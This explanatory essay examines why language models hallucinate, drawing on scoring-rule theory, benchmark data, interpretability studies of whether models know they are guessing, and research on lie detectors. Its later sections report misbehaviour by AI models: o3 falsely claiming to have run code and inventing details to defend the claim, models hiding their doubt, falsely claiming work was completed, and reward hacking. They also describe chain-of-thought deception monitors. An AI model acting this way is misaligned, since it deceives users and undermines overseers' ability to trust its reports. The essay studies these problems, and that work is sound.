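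If a model is asked for a birthday it has never seen and always names a date, one possible answer is valid and 364 are errors, so the cut-off is 1/364. With no information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off, so it classifies every date as an error. That is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half of the statements, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

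The factor of two comes from comparing how often the model writes an error with how often that error appears in the judging task. If the model rates an error above the cut-off, it writes that error with a probability of more than 1/|E|. The same error has a probability of only 1/(2|E|) in the judging task, because half of that task consists of valid statements. The model can also misjudge valid statements by rating them below the cut-off. A calibrated model must still give texts below the cut-off about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and errors account for the rest.

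Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model produced its high-probability texts too often or too rarely, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would make that adjustment.

A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. If the training text gives dates and the model never does, δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. Later training can teach a model to abstain, which makes it less calibrated in this narrow sense.

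*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable for every model. The proof lists all possible models and constructs a set of correct answers that differs from each model's output on at least one question. But it counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever that isn't the designated answer. The proof therefore shows that no model can answer everything correctly, which doesn't rule out a model declining to answer.

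### From one birthday to a fifth of them

To estimate errors over many birthdays, Kalai and colleagues use a quantity that is easier to count. Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and N the number of examples. For birthdays, with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose that 20% of birthday facts appear once, N is 100 million and δ is negligible. The second and third terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the pretrained model should give a false date for at least 18% of birthdays. The usual summary, that a model hallucinates at least about 20% of birthdays if 20% appear once, omits these corrections. With only a million examples, the corrections total about 12 points and the bound falls to roughly 8%.

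The model may well remember the birthdays that appear once. They matter because they indicate how many others are missing, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of the next ones drawn from the same source will be new.

Kalai and colleagues prove the bound in a supplement. Birthdays missing from the training data can't have influenced the model, so the proof can treat them as if they were drawn at random after training. The researchers also describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen and treats all dates as equally likely for the rest. Its error rate is close to 20% when N is large, so the bound could not be much higher.

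The rule fits birthdays better than references to books and articles. Publications tend to be mentioned more than once, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. A poor model can also make mistakes when no fact is missing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one.

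### Why a guess never scores below "I don't know"

Training after pretraining could remove many of these errors, so Kalai and colleagues also explain why they persist. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and a model's best guess has a probability p of being right. Guessing earns p points on average, and abstaining earns 0. For an unknown birthday p is 1/365, so a model that guessed 3,650 of them would gain about 10 points on average, while one that admitted it didn't know would gain none.

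Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response on a test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. This holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answer keys, because some answer must earn the point, so at least one has a better than zero chance. Web search reduces the need to guess, but when a search finds nothing, a wrong guess still scores no worse than abstaining.

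OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how this affects a ranking. Kalai and colleagues compare GPT-5-thinking-mini with the older o4-mini. The last row gives both models' scores with a penalty of 1 point per error.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
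| Score per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each error lost L points, the scores would be equal when 22 − 26L = 24 − 75L, so any penalty above about 0.04 would reverse the order. With the full penalty of 1, both scores are negative, and a model that never answered would score higher.

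For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, then repeated it after telling both models to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, overtaking o4-mini, which scored 20.2%. So GPT-5-mini had scored lower at first because it guessed less often, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

GPT-5-mini's caution was also sensible. When told to guess, it answered about 62% more of the questions but got only about 6% more of them right. It was therefore right on roughly one in ten of the questions it would otherwise have declined, compared with more than four in ten of those it answered without being told to guess.

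### Penalties and open rubrics

A penalty for errors makes some guesses unprofitable. With a penalty of L, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, and abstaining still earns 0. Answering is better when:

p − L(1 − p) > 0

p(1 + L) > L

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold t, the confidence above which a model should answer. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. A test can create the same incentive by giving t points for an abstention and nothing for an error. To match a penalty of 3, it would give 0.75 points for "I don't know".

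Exam boards have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite the entrance exams for India's engineering and medical colleges, as well as older versions of the American SAT. Students taking those exams are told how wrong answers will be marked. When tests of language models have applied penalties, the model has mostly not been told.

Kalai and colleagues want test questions to include the scoring rules, an approach they call an open rubric. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose 3 and "I don't know" earn 0, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. When the penalty is stated, one model can do best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains. Otherwise, a model that guesses readily will do best when the penalty is low, and one that abstains readily will do best when it is high.

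Kalai and colleagues propose adding open rubrics to the benchmarks that developers already care about. A separate test for hallucination would have little influence if dozens of better-known tests still rewarded guesses.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics differ from ordinary use, where people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions a penalty and to keep guessing when it doesn't. A good score would then show that the model can control its guessing when asked, but not that it does so in ordinary use.

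### Ten benchmarks and four models

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs; and Humanity's Last Exam.

The tenth, WildBench, has an AI judge score replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, the judge gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains some factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

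The survey shows that well-known tests reward guessing, but it covers only ten tests and dates from June 2025. Abstaining makes little sense on some of them. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas.

The *Nature* version adds an experiment on whether scoring rules discourage developers from adopting a technique that reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues had four models each answer every SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and gave the first answer if they were or abstained if they weren't. The table shows average scores without and then with this check, where 1 means every answer was right.

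| Model | Rubric hidden, no penalty | Rubric hidden, penalty 1 | Rubric stated, no penalty | Rubric stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

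The first column of scores shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for all four models, but the check also removed many errors. Judging by the scores for Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the technique.

When the rubric was stated, the check raised scores at every penalty, including zero. But the researchers used a different check at zero. The model had been told never to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead. The gain at zero therefore doesn't show that abstaining can improve accuracy.

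The models responded to the stated penalties, abstaining more as the threshold rose in all but one case, but they did not abstain enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by never answering. These scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9, although the instructions had told the models when answering was worthwhile.

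### Objections to the remedy

A benchmark score is not a training reward, and Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". In the *Nature* version, they reply that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, when they choose data, designs and training methods. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues didn't train any models to test it. Their experiment shows which technique a scoring rule would favour, but not how much developers would change what they do if the rule changed.

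The SimpleQA comparison is also some evidence against a strong version of the claim, because OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on this test than o4-mini. Benchmarks may discourage caution without preventing it. The incentive to guess is more direct if a developer uses right-or-wrong scoring as a reward in training, because the same proof then applies to the reward.

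Users might also dislike a model that often abstains. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025), Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield accepts the proof about guessing but predicts that users accustomed to confident answers would leave if ChatGPT said "I don't know" even 30% of the time.

How often a chatbot would need to abstain depends on what people ask. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined half of the SimpleQA questions, but many everyday requests don't depend on obscure facts. Instead of abstaining, a model can give a less precise answer, flag one doubtful detail or ask what the user means. Kalai and colleagues leave these options out of their scoring, which covers only right answers, errors and abstentions.

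Xing's objection is harder to dismiss when applied to human approval. Changing the benchmarks would not change raters' preference for confident answers, so a developer could still find that users rated the more candid model lower. Xing adds that estimating how sure a model is takes extra computation. The consistency check is an example, since it requires two answers and a comparison, while a guess requires only one answer.

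Finally, a penalty helps only if the model can identify which of its answers are doubtful. A model with 95% confidence in a false date will give it under any of the penalties in the experiment, and the negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 show that misplaced confidence was common. Kalai and colleagues reply that judging whether it can answer a question can be easier for a model than answering correctly. A small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. GPT-5-mini's sensible abstentions support this reply, as does the consistency check, which found many errors using only the model's own answers. But the check misses mistakes that the model repeats.

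### How often current models guess

One widely used benchmark, *AA-Omniscience*, has penalised errors since November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built it at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and cite Kalai and colleagues as a reason. It has 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no web access and are instructed that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. This is close to an open rubric, although the instructions don't include the size of the penalty.

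With c right answers, i wrong, p partly right and a abstentions, Jackson and colleagues calculate:

index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The index is a score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. At launch, three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would score zero and come fourth. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and Claude 4.5 Haiku 16%, but Haiku had the higher index because it guessed far less. Its hallucination rate was 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.

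By late 2026, leading models still differed widely. Artificial Analysis reported these hallucination rates in October and November, mostly with the models set to reason at length:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |

A model's effort setting can change its rate a good deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

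These figures are easy to misread. GPT-6.2 Astra did not get 59% of all questions wrong. The denominator contains only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so the rate is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or an abstention. Here are two imaginary models with invented accuracies, each answering 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
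| Right | 900 | 400 |
| Not right | 100 | 600 |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 11% |
| Wrong | 59 | 66 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 5.9% | 6.6% |

Model A guesses far more readily when it doesn't know, but it gives fewer wrong answers because it knows more. The same effect appears on the real leaderboard, where Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right and had the best index, 67. The difference between those figures implies that it got about 12% of all questions wrong, but those wrong answers made up more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B had one of the lowest hallucination rates, 8%, which a model can achieve by abstaining on most of what it doesn't know.

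The hallucination rate is a better measure of undisclosed guesses than the overall error rate, but it still includes mistakes that a model had no reason to doubt and leaves out guesses that turned out to be right. The instructions also ask for the answer alone, without explanation, so a model has little room to give a tentative answer and mark it as uncertain.

Some developers have lowered the rate quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a drop of 38 points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis changed the question set in October, so the higher figure for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models are guessing more again. These results don't show whether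 the new scoring caused the improvements, because developers changed many other things between versions.

In at least one headline score, abstaining now counts for more than a wrong answer. According to Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, Artificial Analysis bases 10% of its overall ranking of models on accuracy in this test and 5% on avoiding hallucinations. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right, gets 20% wrong and abstains on the other 20%. With those weights, guessing on one of the questions it skipped would raise its expected overall score only if the guess were at least 77% likely to be right. If the ranking counted accuracy alone, any guess with a chance of being right would raise the expected score.

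## Whether a model can tell that it is guessing: evidence from inside the network

Penalising wrong answers can teach a model to abstain only if something in the network differs between answers it can recall and answers it is making up. Without such a difference, a model also could not hide that it is guessing. Several research groups have looked for this difference in models' internal activity instead of relying on what the models write.

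### A refusal that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, comes to answer or decline a question. They built a more readable approximation of the network from 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas or a first name. For each prompt, they mapped which features raised or lowered the activity of others, then tested the map by turning features up or down in the real model and observing how its reply changed.

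One question was which sport Michael Batkin plays. When the researchers gave Haiku the start of a sentence to complete, without the chat format, it guessed pickleball. In the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The tracing suggests how this happened:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. The unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
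3. Features related to sport push the model to name one, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, his name activates features for familiar subjects. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues then turned up the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, which made the model falsely name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they turned the same features down while asking about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies like "Underspecified".

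The same mechanism can misfire without any interference. The researchers asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and one by Josh Batson, who worked on the study.

| Name | "Can't answer" features | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Suppressed | Correct sport |
| Michael Batkin | Active | Declined |
| Andrej Karpathy | Suppressed | A famous paper he didn't write |
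| Josh Batson | Active | Declined |

Karpathy's name activated some of the same "known" features as Jordan's, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. So the mechanism seems to respond partly to whether a name is familiar, which is different from whether the model can recall the fact it needs.

The Karpathy answer was a guess, but the familiar name had weakened the model's internal warning. The answer therefore looks more like a failure to register doubt than an attempt to hide it.

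The evidence is limited because the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose to publish successes. They also had to change the features by much more than the amounts seen in normal use. Turning up the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

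### Unfamiliar names and doubtful answers

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. One feature responded to LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another responded to the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented film *20 Angry Men*.

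Ferrando and colleagues found an "unknown" feature in the base model, before any training as a chatbot. When they turned it up in the smallest chat model, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Pretraining therefore seems to produce the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names, and later training can connect it to saying "I don't know". If so, training that rewards guessing might weaken that connection while leaving the distinction intact, though Ferrando and colleagues didn't test this.

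A second result bears more directly on undisclosed guesses. The researchers examined the model's internal activity just before it answered the questions it had not declined. One feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to statements that something is unknown, for example that a fire's cause "remains under investigation". So the model sometimes gave a definite answer even though its internal activity contained a usable but unreliable sign of doubt. Given one right and one wrong answer, the feature would signal more doubt about the right one about 27% of the time.

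A sign that researchers can read inside a model may also have little influence on what the model writes. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* looked for the same distinction in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger, reasoning-tuned model from 2026. A single feature separated known from unknown names with an AUC of 0.81, but turning it up or down did not improve the match between what the model declined to answer and what it didn't know.

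### Alexander's case for knowing guesses

The blogger Scott Alexander draws a stronger conclusion in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, published in March 2026. He compares a language model to a pupil taking a test with no penalty for wrong answers. A pupil who doesn't know who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona could write "John Smith", which has perhaps a one in 10,000 chance of being right, but most pupils would be too embarrassed. Alexander argues that a model has no shame, so it learns to guess whenever a guess might be rewarded, and keeps guessing when people use it.

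On this view, models hallucinate by default, and the question is why they ever stop. The Batkin example fits this view well, since Haiku guessed a sport when completing text but declined to guess when acting as a chatbot.

The school test is a better analogy for the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise than for pretraining. During pretraining, a model can't leave the question blank. It spreads probability over the possible next words, and any probability it puts on wrong words leaves less for the right one. Pretraining rewards the model for treating "John Smith" as very unlikely, not for asserting it. The habit of picking one answer and stating it as fact must depend partly on how developers turn those probabilities into text and what they reward later.

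Alexander also claims that the model knows it is guessing. His evidence is that features related to deception are active when a model hallucinates. He planned to call the post "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends talked him out of it. He accepts that the false answer is the model's best guess, but says the model gives it knowing that it is probably wrong.

### What the deception detectors measured

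Alexander had made a similar claim in an earlier post, *The Road To Honest AI*. He wrote that an internal pattern representing honesty weakens whenever a model hallucinates, and concluded that the model is lying. The post relied on representation engineering, a method from a team that included researchers at the Center for AI Safety. The team gave a model pairs of tasks, told it to be honest in one and dishonest in the other, and found a direction in its internal activity that separated the two. They could then measure how far the activity moved in that direction during any new reply.

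A detector built from pairs of instructed lies and honest answers could respond to any of the differences between them. The lie is false, the model would normally give it a low probability, and the prompt asked for deception. A hallucination is also false, and the model often gives it a low probability, so it could set off the detector even if nothing in the network represented an aim to deceive.

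One of the team's examples shows the ambiguity. The model played a student who had to report a D- to a teacher who had lost the grades. It did so truthfully, yet the detector gave a slight signal of dishonesty. The model had given D a probability of 39.8% and C a probability of 37.3%, which the team took as a sign that the model might have lied. But if the detector responds whenever probability is spread over several answers, it will also respond to an honest guess.

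*On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, a reply to the earlier post, argues that the research doesn't show that the method adds much to linear probes, a well-known kind of classifier. Some researchers have concluded from such probes that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined cases where a probe and the model's output disagreed about whether a statement was true, and found that the probe was often more accurate because it was better calibrated when the model was uncertain. A probe's greater accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model was hiding the truth.

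Later work has the same problem with labels. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) identified features that respond strongly when a prompt tells the model to deceive, but an ordinary hallucination involves no such instruction. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues (2025) found that features automatically labelled "deception" were rarely active when models lied strategically. Wen and colleagues' probe also failed on their persuasive models. So whether a feature labelled "deception" is active doesn't establish whether a model is lying.

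### Consistent answers are not always true

A different objection to Alexander's view is that many hallucinations may carry no internal sign of doubt. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of false answer. If a model has no information about Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, the answer has little to do with her name. If it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it draws a false conclusion from a real association between Obama and the city.

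To sort a model's errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the answer. If this changed the model's predictions by more than it did on average for correct answers, they counted the error as based on an association. They then trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| | Based on an association | Not based on one |
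|---|---|---|
| Example | Obama born in Chicago | Brenda Johnston born in Portland |
| Share of wrong answers | 16% | 84% |
| AUC of the probes | 0.58–0.69 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Declined after training on this kind of error | 33% | 82% |

Errors based on an association looked much like correct answers inside the network. They were a minority of errors overall, but nearly three in ten errors about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views. Users probably ask about popular subjects more often than about obscure ones. The Karpathy answer appears to be this kind of error, since the paper is famous in his field.

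The training that produced the 82% result, which used errors that weren't based on an association, also led the model to decline 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested whether training can teach a model to recognise its own errors. They took ten small open-weight models and trained each to predict how well it would do on a multiple-choice question before answering it. For each question, they calculated two quantities:

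accuracy = probability the model gives to the correct option

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's answers, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 1 if the model always chooses the same option and 0 if it chooses all of them equally often. These made-up cases with four options show how the two can come apart:

| Probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
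|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each other | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each other | 0.01 | 0.88 |

A model that can detect its own errors should predict a low score in the third case, but one that only detects how settled its answer is will treat that case the same as the first.

Before training, the models' written estimates barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics that weren't in the training data. Some of that gain may come from a change of method, because the later estimates came from a probe attached to the network, not from written replies.

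After Qwen3.5-9B trained on medical questions, its predictions for new medical topics correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It predicted high scores on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.99), but the test questions closely resembled the training questions. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions again followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

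The researchers suggest that a model can learn how often it is right on familiar kinds of question, but on other kinds it has to rely on how settled its answer is. Because its training text contains errors, a false answer may be as settled as a true one.

This counts against the idea that a model can generally detect when its answer is false, but supports the narrower idea that it can detect when it is guessing. DeepSeek's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai are a visible example of low consistency, and a model could learn to flag such answers. It would still miss a false answer that it gives every time, as the two-answer check in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did. Yax and colleagues tested only small models that answered without written reasoning, so larger models that check their work may do better.

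### Is "lying" the right word?

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses "lying" only for cases where a model knowingly produces a falsehood to achieve some further objective, and treats hallucinations as unintentional. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, use a similar test, but the falsehood doesn't need to serve a purpose. They ask a model a question in a neutral setting, then again under pressure, for example while it plays the spokesperson of a company with something to hide. If the second answer is false and contradicts the first, it may be a lie.

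An invented birthday would usually fail this test, because a model that gives a different date each time has no settled belief for the false date to contradict. But stating a date as fact also implies that the model knows it, and that may be the false part. If a model said in a neutral setting that it wasn't sure of the date, but then stated one as fact to a user, it would be misreporting its confidence, which is probably the best case for calling some hallucinations lies.

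Even that contradiction may not appear, since Gemma leaned towards "yes" when Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name. The Bullshit Index also compares a model's claims with its separately measured beliefs, but it can't show that a model meant to mislead anyone.

Hopkins and colleagues found lies hard to label even with a neutral answer for comparison. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with the full facts of each case, it changed about 25% of them. When the researchers trained Gemma 3 models to detect their own lies, the AUC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others.

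One possible explanation is that a model can't always inspect the cause of its own answer. In one test, researchers showed a model examples in which the starred option was always right, then put a star next to an option in a new question. The model chose the starred option even when it was wrong, and gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. If the part of the network that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence, the model is making up a reason rather than hiding the real one. The researchers call this confabulation, though they didn't look inside the network to confirm it.

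*Just noise in the neurons* objects to all such mental terms. It argues that even "hallucination" is misleading, because the word implies that a model has senses or an inner world that can go wrong. The essay compares an unfounded statement to an ordinary statistical model's wrong estimate. Alexander also dislikes the word, but because he thinks it makes models seem less like people than they are.

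The experiments don't settle whether a model has a mind. Researchers can still test whether it "knows it is guessing" in the limited sense that its internal activity differs when it guesses and that this difference can affect its reply.

### How far up the scale the evidence goes

In that limited sense, some models can sometimes tell that they are guessing. The clearest evidence comes from Ferrando and colleagues, who found a sign of doubt before answers that the model still gave. When such a model gives a shaky answer without a warning, it is reasonable to call that answer an undisclosed guess, the second step on the scale of concealment. An error like the one about Obama may belong on the first step, because the probes found little to distinguish it from a correct answer.

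None of these experiments on factual guesses provides evidence for the fourth step, in which the model chooses to hide a guess in order to mislead. Lindsey and colleagues produced a false answer about Batkin by making the model treat his name as familiar, without changing anything that represented the user or what the user might believe. A better test would hold the model's uncertainty constant and vary whether the user could check the answer.

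These studies mostly examined small or older models answering short factual questions, so they leave open how the leading models of late 2026 behave. Ignorance is also a less plausible explanation when an agent falsely reports its own actions than when a model gets a fact wrong. A model that never learned a person's birthday may have no reliable sign that its answer is wrong, but an agent that skipped a test usually has a record of its own steps available, and some agents admit the omission when asked.

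## Claims of work not done: from o3 to GPT-6, and Claude from Opus 4.5 to Mythos

OpenAI's o3, which reasons in writing before it answers, was an early example of a model claiming to have done work it hadn't. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users questioned these claims, it tended to defend them by inventing more detail.

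Transluce suggested several causes, including training that rewards only correct final answers. The model also loses access to its written reasoning after each reply, so if a user later asks how it reached an answer, it may have to guess. That could explain some of the invented defences, but not why a model claims to have run code in the same reply in which it ran none.

### Missing images and broken tools

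In August 2025, OpenAI reported tests of this behaviour in the GPT-5 system card. It defined deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. This definition doesn't require intent to mislead. It covers a confident answer when the model's reasoning was full of doubt (the second step on the scale of concealment) and a claim to have searched the web when the search failed (the third).

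Most of the tests gave the model a task that it couldn't complete as asked. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about scientific charts, disabled web browsing tools or made them return errors, and assigned coding tasks that required hardware or network access the model didn't have. It also used AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that a model should decline because they are unanswerable or lack necessary information.

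| Test | What OpenAI measured | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing images | Deceptive replies | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tools | Deceptive replies | 61% | 11% |
| Coding with an obstacle | Deceptive replies | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench | Questions correctly declined | 44% | 53% |

The first figure for o3 is rounded. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time. The model needed no rare knowledge to avoid this, because it only had to say that there was no image.

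GPT-5 did much better on the first three tests, but OpenAI had trained it on tasks of the same kinds and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The results therefore show the training worked in the situations it was designed for. The improvement on AbstentionBench was much smaller, which may mean the training carried over only partly to other situations. The comparison isn't exact, because that benchmark measures whether a model declines to answer, not whether it misreports what it did.

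Wrong answers to factual questions also fell much less than misreporting did. Without web access, GPT-5 answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, compared with 46% for o3. Evidently, a developer can make a model much more honest about a missing image without making it much less likely to answer an obscure question wrongly.

OpenAI suggested that models pick up some deceptive behaviour from their pretraining text and learn more of it during reinforcement learning, when the behaviour fools unreliable graders. The graders may not be people, so this explanation is broader than one based on human approval.

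### Estimating deception in real conversations

OpenAI also looked for deception in conversations representative of ordinary use, using a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5.

On a set of labelled conversations, about 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught about 84% of the deceptive replies. The 81% figure depends on how common deception is, so if deception was more common in the labelled set than in real conversations, a larger share of the monitor's flags on real conversations would be false alarms.

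Suppose the monitor catches 84% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If p is the true share of deceptive replies, then:

share flagged = 0.84p + 0.01(1 − p)

Solving this for the two models gives true rates of about 4.6% for o3 and 1.3% for GPT-5. Nearly half of GPT-5's flags would be false alarms, and the real improvement would be larger than the improvement in flagged rates. The 1% is made up, but the example shows why a small difference between flagged rates is hard to interpret.

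The flagged behaviour also varies widely in importance. In one category, GPT-5 did worse than o3 because it more often left out citations that its instructions required. In many of those cases, there was no relevant source to cite.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI forecasts the behaviour of newer models from conversations with older ones:

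1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a grader label that reply for each kind of misbehaviour. In this study the grader was GPT-5 Thinking, with a separate prompt for each kind.
4. Treat the share of labelled replies as the forecast. After release, run the same graders on real conversations to see how accurate it was.

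This avoids a weakness of the tests with missing images, which show what a model does when something has gone wrong but not how often that happens in ordinary use. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2.

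The method works best for large changes. When the real rate of a behaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For smaller changes, its estimates for GPT-5.4 were better in only three of nine categories than assuming the rate had stayed the same.

The sample also left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and conversations with file attachments. So it can't show how often an agent misreports its work on a long programming task, or how often a model invents the contents of an uploaded file it failed to open. OpenAI studies coding agents separately, using its own employees' work.

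### Concealed uncertainty and false claims of completion

Two of the categories that OpenAI tracks are directly relevant to hidden guesses. Judging by its name, "concealed uncertainty" covers doubts that the model doesn't pass on, such as when its reasoning notes that a program might fail on negative numbers but its reply calls the program correct. "Misrepresenting work completion" likewise appears to cover claims to have finished work that it hasn't, such as saying that it updated six files when it updated four. The grader's prompt determines what each measure actually counts.

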